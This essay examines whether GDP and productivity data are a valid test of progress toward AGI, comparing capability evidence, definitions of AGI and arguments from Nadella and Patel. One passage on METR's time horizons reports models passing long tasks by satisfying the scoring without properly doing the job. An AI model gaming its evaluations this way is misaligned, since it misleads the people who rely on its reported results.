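# Whether economic impact is a valid test of progress toward AGI

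## What would it mean to test progress toward AGI by its economic impact?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, partly because they rely on different evidence. Some look at what AI systems can do in laboratories and tests, while others look at how the systems change output, wages and paid work. An economic test is any rule that treats such economic changes, or their absence, as evidence of how close AGI is.

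In late 2026, the evidence of AI's capabilities is stronger than the evidence of its economic impact. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR found that the best models can complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Yet Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's effects on aggregate productivity appear small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*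 (2026), the economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

These findings are consistent because some concern capability and others concern realised economic impact. Capability is what a system can do when someone runs it competently, whether or not anyone does. Realised economic impact is how much people's use of AI has already changed output, productivity, wages, employment or revenue. Much has to happen before capability produces economic impact.

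### From a capable system to a published figure

An AI system that could do a bookkeeper's work would enter invoices, match payments to bank records, chase discrepancies and close the accounts each month. To raise a country's measured productivity, it must do this work reliably and cheaply enough to be worth using. Firms must then adopt it and reorganise around it, output must rise relative to the hours and equipment used, and statisticians must record the rise.

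Even the capability is hard to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the best-known method. METR's researchers estimate how long each test task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that duration. The model's time horizon is the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model, as Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains. Those were software tasks, and bookkeeping is different work. Some of it, such as matching a payment to an invoice, has a checkable answer, but deciding whether a new roof is a repair or an investment takes judgment. Faisal reports that the models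 METR tested in November still fell short of people on judgment-heavy work.

A 50% success rate is also a strange standard for bookkeeping. METR therefore calculates a second horizon at 80% success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's figures as of October 2026, gives horizons of 16 hours or more at 50% success and 3 to 4 hours at 80%, and the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant as models improved. It adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had satisfied the scoring without properly doing the job, as a bookkeeping system would if it invented an entry to make the ledger balance.

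How reliable an AI must be for a firm to use it depends on the cost of checking its work. Suppose a month-end close costs $400 when a bookkeeper does it and $5 when the AI does, that a person checks every result and catches every failure, and that the bookkeeper redoes the failures. If each check costs $100, the average close costs $305 at a 50% success rate, so the AI is worth using. If a proper check takes nearly as long as the work and costs $300, the average rises to $505, and the firm is better off without the AI. Even at 80% success, the average is $385, and few owners would change how they work to save $15. Two firms can therefore get very different economic value from the same system, even though its test score is the same.

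Firms then have to adopt the technology. In July 2026, Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that most firms had not yet used it on any real scale (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). He said that perhaps a tenth had worked out how to use it and had gained a lot. Some others had hired people to experiment with it, but the extra hours had not produced anything, so their productivity had fallen for now. A company that pays for a bookkeeper, a software licence and a consultant at the same time would be in this last group.

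Adopting AI does not by itself raise output. If an AI closes a company's accounts in an hour and the bookkeeper stays on with less to do, the company produces what it did before with the same paid hours. Productivity rises when the company gives the bookkeeper other useful work, takes on more customers, or cuts the hours it pays for. Firms have historically been slow to make such changes. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but point out that its contribution to growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches the higher level. A technology that eventually makes an economy 10% more productive adds about 1.9 percentage points a year to growth if the change takes five years, and about half a point if it takes twenty.

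A single occupation is also a very small part of an economy. If bookkeeping accounted for 1% of all hours worked, and AI removed the need for all of those hours while total output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by about 1%, once. Spread over five years, that is about 0.2% a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation in the data. The economist Dean Baker argues in *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data* that an economy-wide gain requires benefits in nearly every sector, including hotels, hospitals and hair salons, or enormous benefits in a few. He also expects AI to create some new work, as the internet created the need for virus protection, and those added hours would reduce the gain.

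### What the statistics count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Statisticians count a bakery's bread but not its bookkeeping, which is an input to the bread. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because people work more effectively or because they have more equipment. Total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain, is meant to separate these causes. In the standard accounting, growth in labour productivity equals growth in total factor productivity plus capital's share of income times the growth in capital per hour worked, with a further term for changes in workers' skills. If capital's share is one third and capital per hour worked grows by 3%, labour productivity rises by 1% even if total factor productivity and skills stay the same.

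AI is hard to measure within this scheme. The US national accounts have no line for it, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) explain in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Businesses often get AI free or bundled with something else they buy. Suppose the bakery pays the same as last year for accounting software that now does the books by itself. Statisticians should record that the bakery is getting more for its money, but to do so they must estimate how the software's price would have changed if its quality had stayed the same, which is difficult. Errors in measuring inputs or outputs end up in total factor productivity, because it is a residual. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, note that GDP also largely omits what consumers gain from services they do not pay for, such as free chatbots.

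### What would make the test valid

Doctors judge a diagnostic test by two kinds of error. A false negative is a negative result in a patient who has the disease, and a false positive is a positive result in a patient who does not. If economic impact is the test and the condition is that AGI is close, a false negative would be an economy that shows little effect from AI a year or two before AGI arrives. Any break between what a system can do and what economic statistics record could produce one. The system might work, but checking its output costs too much, firms have not reorganised to use it, or the statistics miss an improvement delivered through a software subscription.

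How much flat productivity figures should change anyone's mind depends on how likely they would be even if AGI were near. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive within three years or to be decades away. Suppose flat figures are 95% likely if it is decades away and 80% likely if it is near, because adoption takes time. Seeing flat figures should then lower the estimate that AGI is near from 50% to about 46%. But if flat figures would be only 20% likely with AGI near, seeing them should lower the estimate to about 17%. Much of the argument over economic tests is about whether the right number is closer to 80% or 20%, though the people arguing seldom put it that way.

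The AI boom offers a possible example of a false positive. Using the Federal Reserve's large economic model, Furman estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 the surge in data centre construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. (The effect is small because American firms import most of the equipment, and imports do not add to GDP.) Both figures measure the effect of spending and exclude any productivity gain from AI. The construction would have added just as much to GDP if the AI had turned out not to work. An end to the boom could also produce a false negative, because growth could slow while the models kept improving. Furman estimates that if the data centre boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year.

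Labour productivity is open to the same mistake. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that measured US growth rose from about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% a year since 2022, but warns that the data are too thin to credit AI. Firms may instead have been working people and machines harder. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey compares the headline growth rate of 1.8% for the last quarter of 2025 with the 0.2% shown by a San Francisco Fed measure that removes this effect. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first is for a single quarter at an annual rate and the second covers a full year, but they show how much the result can depend on the choice of series.

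Comparing industries is a better test than looking at the national total because it helps rule out some of these other causes. Economic Innovation Group (2026) plotted the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 against the sector's use of AI. If AI caused a speed-up, it should be larger in information and finance than in mining and construction. However, about half of the later period came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so even a clear pattern might partly reflect the pandemic and remote work.

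A test can also give the right answer too late. Antibodies in the blood are good evidence that someone has had an infection, but they take a week or more to appear, so they are a poor guide to whether that person should stay at home today. Economic growth may also be a late sign of AI progress. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable expectation. On their account, anyone who waited for double-digit growth before believing in the explosion would wait well over a decade.

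The history of computing shows how long a technology's economic impact can take to appear in the statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels count about 13 years from that remark to a consensus that information technology had contributed substantially to US growth. Part of the delay was the time computers took to spread and improve, and part was due to how the statistics were compiled. The Bureau of Economic Analysis changed how it measured quantities in 1996 and began to treat software as an investment only in 1999. Better data collection would reduce the delay in measurement, but not the time a technology takes to spread and improve.

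### Evidence, importance and definition

People often argue that GDP has barely moved, so AGI must be far off, so there is no hurry. Whether slow GDP growth is evidence that AGI is far off depends on the false negatives and delays just described. Concluding that there is no hurry also requires a view about what people should care about.

People can reasonably care about different points in the chain from capability to economic impact. A bookkeeper deciding whether to retrain needs to know about adoption and wages, not whether the system counts as AGI. A government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks has to look at capability. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose that safety and security measures follow capability, since a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used. Labour and education policy,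 they suggest, can follow observed economic change, which leaves more time to watch and adjust. On that view, the same economic data could be a good guide for a labour ministry but a dangerous one for a security agency.

Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will first exist, whereas economists usually forecast when the economy will change. One person can predict AGI by 2030, another can predict no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both can be right. Some people include the economic change in their definition of the target. "Transformative AI", for example, means AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Under that definition, the absence of such a change proves that transformative AI has not arrived, however capable current systems are, but does not prove that it is far away.

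## How do definitions of AGI settle in advance what economic data can show?

The definition of transformative AI includes an economic change, but most definitions of AGI do not. Some are based on how an AI compares with a human mind, or on whether it could do people's jobs. Others are based on how much the economy would change if firms used the AI, or on how much the economy has already changed. GDP figures can therefore be decisive under one definition and nearly irrelevant under another.

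### Four kinds of definition

Cognitive definitions compare an AI with a human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on about a century of test results, to choose ten areas such as reasoning, working memory and hearing. Each area counts for 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Neither model earned any points for storing new long-term memories, one of the ten areas, so neither could have scored above 90%.

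The paper describes its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", although one of its 33 authors is Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist known for work on technology and productivity. It does not present the score as a direct predictor of automation or of how AI will spread through the economy, and it leaves economic measurement to other work.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, also concentrate on cognitive tasks in *Levels of AGI*. They rank systems by performance and by the range of tasks covered. A "Competent AGI" is at least as good as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks. One of their principles is to judge potential rather than deployment, so a system that can do the required tasks qualifies even if nobody has released it. They argue that requiring deployment would bring legal and social obstacles into a technical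 judgment, and they use labour as an example, distinguishing the ability to replace workers from actually having replaced them.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Systems could meet this definition without anyone employing them, although people often call it an economic definition. METR's *AGI*, a short primer, quotes an earlier definition, from 1997, of AI systems that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. This definition also doesn't require anyone to use the systems. METR's own working definition is less clear on this point, because it requires that AI "automates" nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, which could mean that AI can do the work or that it already does.

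*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the main survey of AI researchers, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when every occupation would be fully automatable. For both questions, it told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Since both questions are about feasibility and occupations consist of tasks, most of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the two wordings lead people to think, which is a reason to distrust both dates. Slow deployment might explain the gap if the question about occupations required economic deployment as well as capability, as Sarma and colleagues write, but the survey's instruction excludes deployment.

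Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed an "Economic Turing Test" of whether AI can do a job (described in Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026, *Pathways to AGI*). An AI agent does the job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer hires it. Mann would say that transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve. This threshold is much closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI than to an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Passing the test shows what the agent can do, whether or not other employers hire it.

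A third approach defines AI by the impact it would have under a stated condition. In a 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra counts software as transformative if it would raise the world economy's growth rate about tenfold, from roughly 2–3% a year to 20–30%, assuming that people used it everywhere it was profitable. Cotra chose the factor of ten because world growth rose about that much over the Industrial Revolution.

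A realised-impact definition requires the change to have already happened. For example, Holden Karnofsky's original definition of transformative AI, from 2016, requires the AI to bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. METR lists two such definitions for AGI, one based on $100 billion in profits and the other on the 10% world growth rate that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested as a benchmark. The profit figure, which comes from an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, is a less clear example of this kind of definition than it seems.

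### A definition with money attached

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived. In July 2019 OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

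Those words are a poor basis for dividing money. The software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) points out that a contract that depends on knowing when AGI exists needs a more concrete definition. In December 2024 the news outlet The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this requirement as an addition to wording much like the charter's, so the systems would have had to meet both conditions.

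The reported words of the clause refer to an ability to earn $100 billion, which a company can have before it earns the money, as a drug company does on the day a regulator approves its new medicine. On this reading, the clause resembles Cotra's conditional definition, and OpenAI's losses would not show that its systems fell short. People usually retell the clause as though OpenAI had to earn the $100 billion first. The Decoder, for example, reasoned that the threshold could be many years away because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, which follows if OpenAI must actually earn the profits.

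Even if OpenAI had to earn the $100 billion, that is only about a third of one percent of annual US GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion, and OpenAI could have built up the total over many years. Some of the profit might also have come from customers who switched from another software company, which would add little or nothing to GDP. OpenAI could therefore have met the best-known economic definition of AGI without any visible change in national statistics.

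In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). The announcement gave no criterion for the panel to apply. OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. However, Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, so it had less to lose from a declaration than before.

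These terms gave OpenAI a reason to want AGI declared early and Microsoft a reason to want it declared late. Fletcher and Vu Khan suggest that such a threshold may reward delay, vagueness about what systems can do, and drift in the definition. They also note that Musk's filings against OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 and two of its variants had already achieved a form of AGI. Everyone involved had much the same facts about GPT-4 but different interests in whether it was called AGI.

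On April 27, 2026, the companies announced terms that no longer seem to depend on AGI. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but other companies can now have one too. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concludes that the clause is dead, which is a reasonable inference from the dates and the cap. However, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the public documents do not reveal why the companies changed the terms or whether the expert panel still has a role. Over seven years, the two companies tried the charter's words, a profit figure and a panel of experts before settling on calendar dates, even though both had a strong interest in a workable definition of AGI.

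### One system, four verdicts

Suppose an AI system could do 90% of desk jobs better than the people who hold them, but firms use it in only 5% of those jobs. It may or may not be cheaper than those people once the cost of checking its work is included.

The effect on GDP would be modest. If desk jobs account for 40% of all hours worked, the system is in use for 2% of hours. If it does all the work in those jobs, and the people who held them move to equally productive work, output gets a one-time rise of about 2%. Spread over four years, that adds half a percentage point a year to growth, or a quarter of a point if the system takes over only half of the work. In the table below, "flat GDP" means growth that stays this close to its usual rate.

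| Definition | Does the system qualify? | What would flat GDP prove? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive: matches the mental abilities of a well-educated adult | Perhaps. It may lack abilities that the jobs do not need | Nothing directly |
| Able to do the work: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Yes, if only desk work counts. Otherwise it depends on how much of all work is desk work | Nothing directly |
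| Conditional impact: tenfold faster growth if people used it wherever profitable | Unknown | Little, until firms use it wherever it pays |
| Realised impact, in profit: $100 billion earned | Depends on what the seller can charge | Almost nothing |
| Realised impact, in growth: a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | No | That it has not arrived, but not that it is far away |

Under a cognitive definition of AGI, the verdict is uncertain because a system can do a job without having the abilities a person would use. Hendrycks and colleagues test for those abilities directly because an AI might compensate for missing ones on more general tasks. An AI bookkeeper that cannot form lasting memories might keep a file of each client's instructions and reread it every morning. The client would not care, but the system could still lose points for memory. The tests also cover keeping a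 musical beat, which few desk jobs require.

Whether the system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter depends on which work "most" refers to. If desk jobs make up 40% of the value of all work, then 90% of them is only 36% of the total, and the system falls short. It passes only if desk jobs make up more than about 56% of the total or if physical work is excluded, and the charter's definition doesn't specify which work counts. The system would fail Grace and colleagues' stricter standard regardless of these shares, because it cannot do every task.

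GDP's value as evidence changes over time only under the conditional definition. Suppose firms could profitably use a system in most desk jobs but have so far adopted it in only 5% of them. The situation Cotra describes does not yet exist, so flat GDP reveals little about what would happen if it did. But if firms have stopped at 5% because checking the system's work costs too much in the other jobs, they are already using it wherever it is profitable. Once the economy has had time to adjust, flat GDP would then show that the system is not transformative in Cotra's sense, however many jobs it can do. To tell which case applies, a forecaster would need to find out why the other 95% of jobs do not use the system, which GDP figures cannot show.

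Only the definition in the last row requires GDP growth. Under the cognitive and work-based definitions, growth is at most a symptom of AGI, and the value of growth data as evidence depends on how likely flat figures would be if AGI had arrived.

Rapid growth would not prove that AGI exists in the cognitive sense, just as flat GDP would not prove that it doesn't. Suppose a thousand specialised systems, each good at one kind of work, together made the world economy grow ten times as fast. None of them would have the breadth that a cognitive definition requires.

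### Is economic value the wrong thing to define AGI by?

In a June 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones grades definitions of AGI by how well each would serve a public body that had to decide whether a particular system was AGI. Each definition gets a low, partial or high rating on five criteria, with no total score. For definitions that refer to economic work, the paper grades the wording of OpenAI's charter, which gets "partial" on all five.

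| Criterion | The question | Why the charter's wording scores "partial" |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalisability | Could competent people agree on the result of a test? | It is measurable in principle, but does not separate feasible automation from actual adoption |
| Generality | Does it require breadth across fields fixed in advance? | It requires breadth, but whoever applies it chooses the occupations |
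| Autonomy | Is it explicit about whether the AI must act on its own? | "Highly autonomous" comes with no condition that anyone could check |
| Reference standard | Better than whom, and at what? | It names human workers, but not which ones, or at what quality and cost |
| Stability | Will the rule mean the same thing in later years? | Work changes slowly, but there is no procedure for updating the list of occupations |

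Hendrycks and colleagues' cognitive definition scores high on operationalisability, generality and reference standard. The looser definition, that AI is AGI once it beats people at most cognitive tasks, scores "partial" on operationalisability and low on everything else.

These grades deserve limited weight. Aguilera Briones chose the criteria, selected the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same grades. The charter's definition is also a single phrase from a mission statement. A more careful version, such as a survey question that specifies feasibility, avoids part of the first complaint. Aguilera Briones also grades the definitions for one purpose, and accepts that someone who wanted to forecast AI progress, or to trigger safety measures early, would weigh the criteria differently.

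Aguilera Briones's argument that feasibility is difficult to establish without deployment is harder to dismiss than the other complaints. Nobody can be sure that an AI can do a bookkeeper's job until it has kept the books of some real companies through a year-end and perhaps an audit. If so, economic evidence matters even to people who define AGI purely by capability. But they need evidence from a close study of the firms that have tried the system, and those firms may be far too few to affect GDP.

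The paper's strongest defence of economic definitions is that they measure what society cares about, which is AGI's effect on work, and so connect an abstract argument to something observable. The paper's main objection to them is that "economic value is not a cognitive property". AI can displace workers without matching their abilities, because it is cheap and available at any hour. A machine translator that is worse than a professional can still take much of the professional's business. AI can also match human thinking in areas where hardly anyone is paid, so a system that proves famous theorems may be extraordinarily capable and still replace very few workers.

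The objection is strongest against realised-impact definitions. It is weaker against the charter, since a machine translator that wins customers by being cheap has not outperformed a human at translation. Mann's hiring test falls in between, because an employer might hire a mediocre agent if its price were low enough.

Defenders of economic definitions can reply that cognitive definitions leave out abilities that work requires. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude "specialized economically valuable know-how" and physical skills. A well-educated adult who did well on all of their tests might still not know how to close a company's accounts or handle a tax inspection. People learn such things on the job, and an AI with human-level memory and reasoning might plausibly do the same, but someone would have to put it in the job to find out. Much office work also involves conflicting goals,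 missing information and unclear rules. Fletcher and Vu Khan argue that human intelligence often shows itself in these conditions, whereas benchmarks mostly reward performance on well-specified tasks.

A definition can allow for this without measuring economic impact. Morris and colleagues, for instance, want tests of AGI to use realistic tasks that people value, whether that value is economic, social or artistic. The reply is therefore a good argument for trying AI systems on real jobs before deciding what they can do, but it gives no reason to wait for the results to appear in GDP.

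### Which disagreements are only about words

People who disagree about AGI can check whether their disagreement is only verbal by replacing the term with the definition each has in mind. Fletcher and Vu Khan report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that current models have already reached a kind of AGI, and that she compares Claude's coding with that of the company's top engineers. Someone who uses Hendrycks and colleagues' definition could accept the comparison and still deny that Claude is AGI, because good coding can contribute only part of the score. The two need not disagree about what Claude can do. Similarly, two people can agree that a system could do 90% of desk jobs, but one calls it AGI for that reason while the other refuses because GDP is flat.

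Microsoft and OpenAI's lawyers knew that disagreements about definitions can still have consequences. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises in 2024 in which participants recommended very different measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Other disagreements persist even when everyone agrees on a definition. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Experts can also disagree widely on questions that leave little room to argue about words. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. Williams reported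 that Alpöge solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026.

The remaining economic disagreements are of this second kind. Suppose two people use the charter's definition, count only desk work, and accept that the system can do 90% of it. They therefore agree that AGI has arrived, but one expects firms to use the system in half of desk jobs within three years, and the other expects it to take thirty. If growth is still ordinary five years later, the first person was wrong about how quickly firms adopt AI or how much output rises when they do, but that wouldn't show that the system was not AGI.

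## Why do some hold that useful work is the only honest measure?

Some people doubt that a system able to do 90% of desk work would remain in use in only 5% of desk jobs for long. If it could really do the work, they argue, firms would be paying for it, and until they do, people should be suspicious of AI companies' claims and test scores as evidence of its abilities. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took a version of this view in 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later turned it into an argument with premises others can check.

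### Nadella's 10% benchmark

In Patel's *Satya Nadella*, an interview from February 2025, Nadella said that the first thing to look for from AI is GDP growth, and that people who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution should expect growth to match. He called an AI company's announcement that it has reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. At an investors' meeting that year, he applied the same figure to the developed world alone, saying that AGI has arrived when those countries are growing at 10% (GeekWire, 2025).

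Nadella's growth figures are imprecise. In the interview, he mentioned 10%, 7% and an inflation-adjusted 5% in quick succession, but an economy that grows at 10% a year doubles in about seven years, while one that grows at 5% takes about fourteen. He also said that developed countries were growing at about 2%, or zero after inflation, but the usual 2% figure is already adjusted for inflation. An AI as important as the steam engine could fail a 10% test, since Britain's growth stayed below about 3% a year in most decades of the Industrial Revolution.

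His reasoning is better than his numbers. AI companies control the supply side: they build the data centres, train the models and choose which results to publish. They cannot make a hospital or a car factory get more done. Nadella expects the biggest winners to be the industries that use AI, so growth across the whole economy would be evidence that AI companies could not manufacture by themselves. (Their construction spending does raise GDP a little, as Furman's estimates show, but nowhere near enough to produce 10% growth.)

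Nadella also doubts that "all cognitive labour" is a fixed target. If an AI sorts a manager's email, the manager's job becomes reviewing the three drafts that matter. Once the AI can do that too, he expects the manager to have some other task. On this view, AI might never finish automating knowledge work, so a definition of AGI that required it might never be met, whereas economic growth can be measured whatever work people do.

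The benchmark also suits Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* notes that the company's cloud business depends on many industries adopting AI. Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, which gave Nadella a reason to favor a demanding test. He was not a neutral judge of OpenAI's milestones, though that does not make the benchmark wrong.

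In 2026 Nadella has mostly treated growth as what would justify the money spent on AI, rather than as a test of whether AGI exists. At Davos in January, he warned that AI would lose the "social permission" to consume scarce energy unless it improved people's lives, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026). Angelo (2026) reports that in the same session he treated growth that came only from investment as a possible sign of a bubble. Asked about a bubble in July, he told CNN that AI had to produce growth across the economy or "we're not going to have this movie end well", according to Stanciuc's *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (2026). By November he was calling himself "AGI-pilled", at least about what AI might do to the economy and politics, according to a report from The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says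 He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026).

In his latest essay, *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, Nadella (2026) goes further and writes, "Intelligence is an input to economic growth, not a measure of it." He argues that models are already "plenty capable" for much everyday office work, and that firms now need to work out how much intelligence each task is worth and get a verifiable result at a reasonable cost. This is hard to reconcile with using GDP to test for AGI. If models can already do much of the work in an office and growth is still ordinary, then slow growth mainly reflects how firms use the models. Microsoft sells tools for using them better, so Nadella has an interest in this view too.

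### What is wrong with test scores

The complaint about benchmark hacking does not depend on Nadella's motives. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a company that knows roughly what the tasks look like can train for them. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says that the labs have spent billions of dollars paying doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and model answers aimed at the capabilities that benchmarks measure. If he is right, some of the improvement in scores reflects how much training material the labs bought, and is weaker evidence of how the model would handle work it was not prepared for.

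Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar point in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview. He found it hard to reconcile the models' excellent results on difficult tests with their economic impact, which lagged far behind. A model might fix a bug by introducing a second one, then bring back the first when the user complained about the second. One of his explanations was that researchers design training tasks with the tests in mind. He compared the models to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after practising for 10,000 hours. Most people would expect a student who does well after 100 hours to have a better career.

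Tests can mislead even when nobody trains for them. In a 2025 essay, *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, observed that AI had beaten the world champions at chess and Go and most people on law exams, while GDP had barely changed. Yao called this the "utility problem" and traced it to differences between tests and real work. In a typical test, the model gets a complete task and works alone until it finishes, whereas an employee keeps asking the customer or the boss what they want. A typical test also scores each task separately and averages the results. A software engineer who fixes 500 bugs in one company's code gets to know that code far better along the way, but a model that learned nothing from one bug to the next would lose no marks.

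Paying customers check for these things without trying to. They bring messy tasks, change the instructions halfway through, see whether the results are useful, and can cancel their subscriptions. But they can be fooled for a while. A company may buy AI because its competitors have, or because the seller charges less than the service costs to run. The firms Furman described spent money hiring people to experiment with AI and got no extra output. Productivity gains are harder to fake than sales, but they take longer to appear.

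The charge of benchmark hacking is weaker now than when Nadella made it. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until Alpöge produced one with Claude in November 2026, as Williams reported, so no company could have trained a model on one. But the mathematical results of 2026 do not answer Yao's complaint, because a proof is an unusually tidy product that a computer can check line by line. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* forecasts that AI could be vastly better than people at mathematics for several years and still be worse than them at most white-collar jobs, with world growth below 10%. If so, even honest evidence of mathematical ability, such as these proofs, is weak evidence of how well AI can do bookkeeping.

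### Patel's argument from spending

Patel came to his view partly by trying to use AI in his own business. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy up interview transcripts, choose clips and help write essays (Patel, 2025, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*). These were short text-based tasks that should have suited the models perfectly, but he rated the results five out of ten. He was most bothered that the models did not improve with practice. A human editor notices what the audience likes and gets better over the months, but a model forgets the user's corrections when the session ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next one.

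Patel rejected the idea that large companies were slow to use AI because their managers were stodgy. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had suggested on his podcast that white-collar work would be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped, because companies could collect training data for each task. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear in that case.

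By December he had a general argument. People who explain AI's small economic impact by saying that technology takes a long time to spread are using "cope", he wrote, to gloss over what the models cannot do. His reasoning has five steps:

1. An AGI could do the work of human knowledge workers.
2. Firms would find it easier to take on an AGI than to hire a person.
3. Firms would therefore spend trillions of dollars a year on AGI labour.
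4. They are spending nothing like that on today's models.
5. So today's models lack the capabilities of human knowledge workers.

The second step compares AI to a new employee instead of making the usual comparison to earlier technologies such as electricity. An AGI could read a company's entire message history and shared files within minutes. Hiring people is also risky, because employers find it hard to tell good candidates from bad ones, whereas a firm that had found one good AGI worker could start another copy. Patel borrows a comparison to immigrants from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. When people say that new technologies take a long time to integrate into the economy, Byrnes points out that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants do it straight away, and says that an AGI could do whatever they do.

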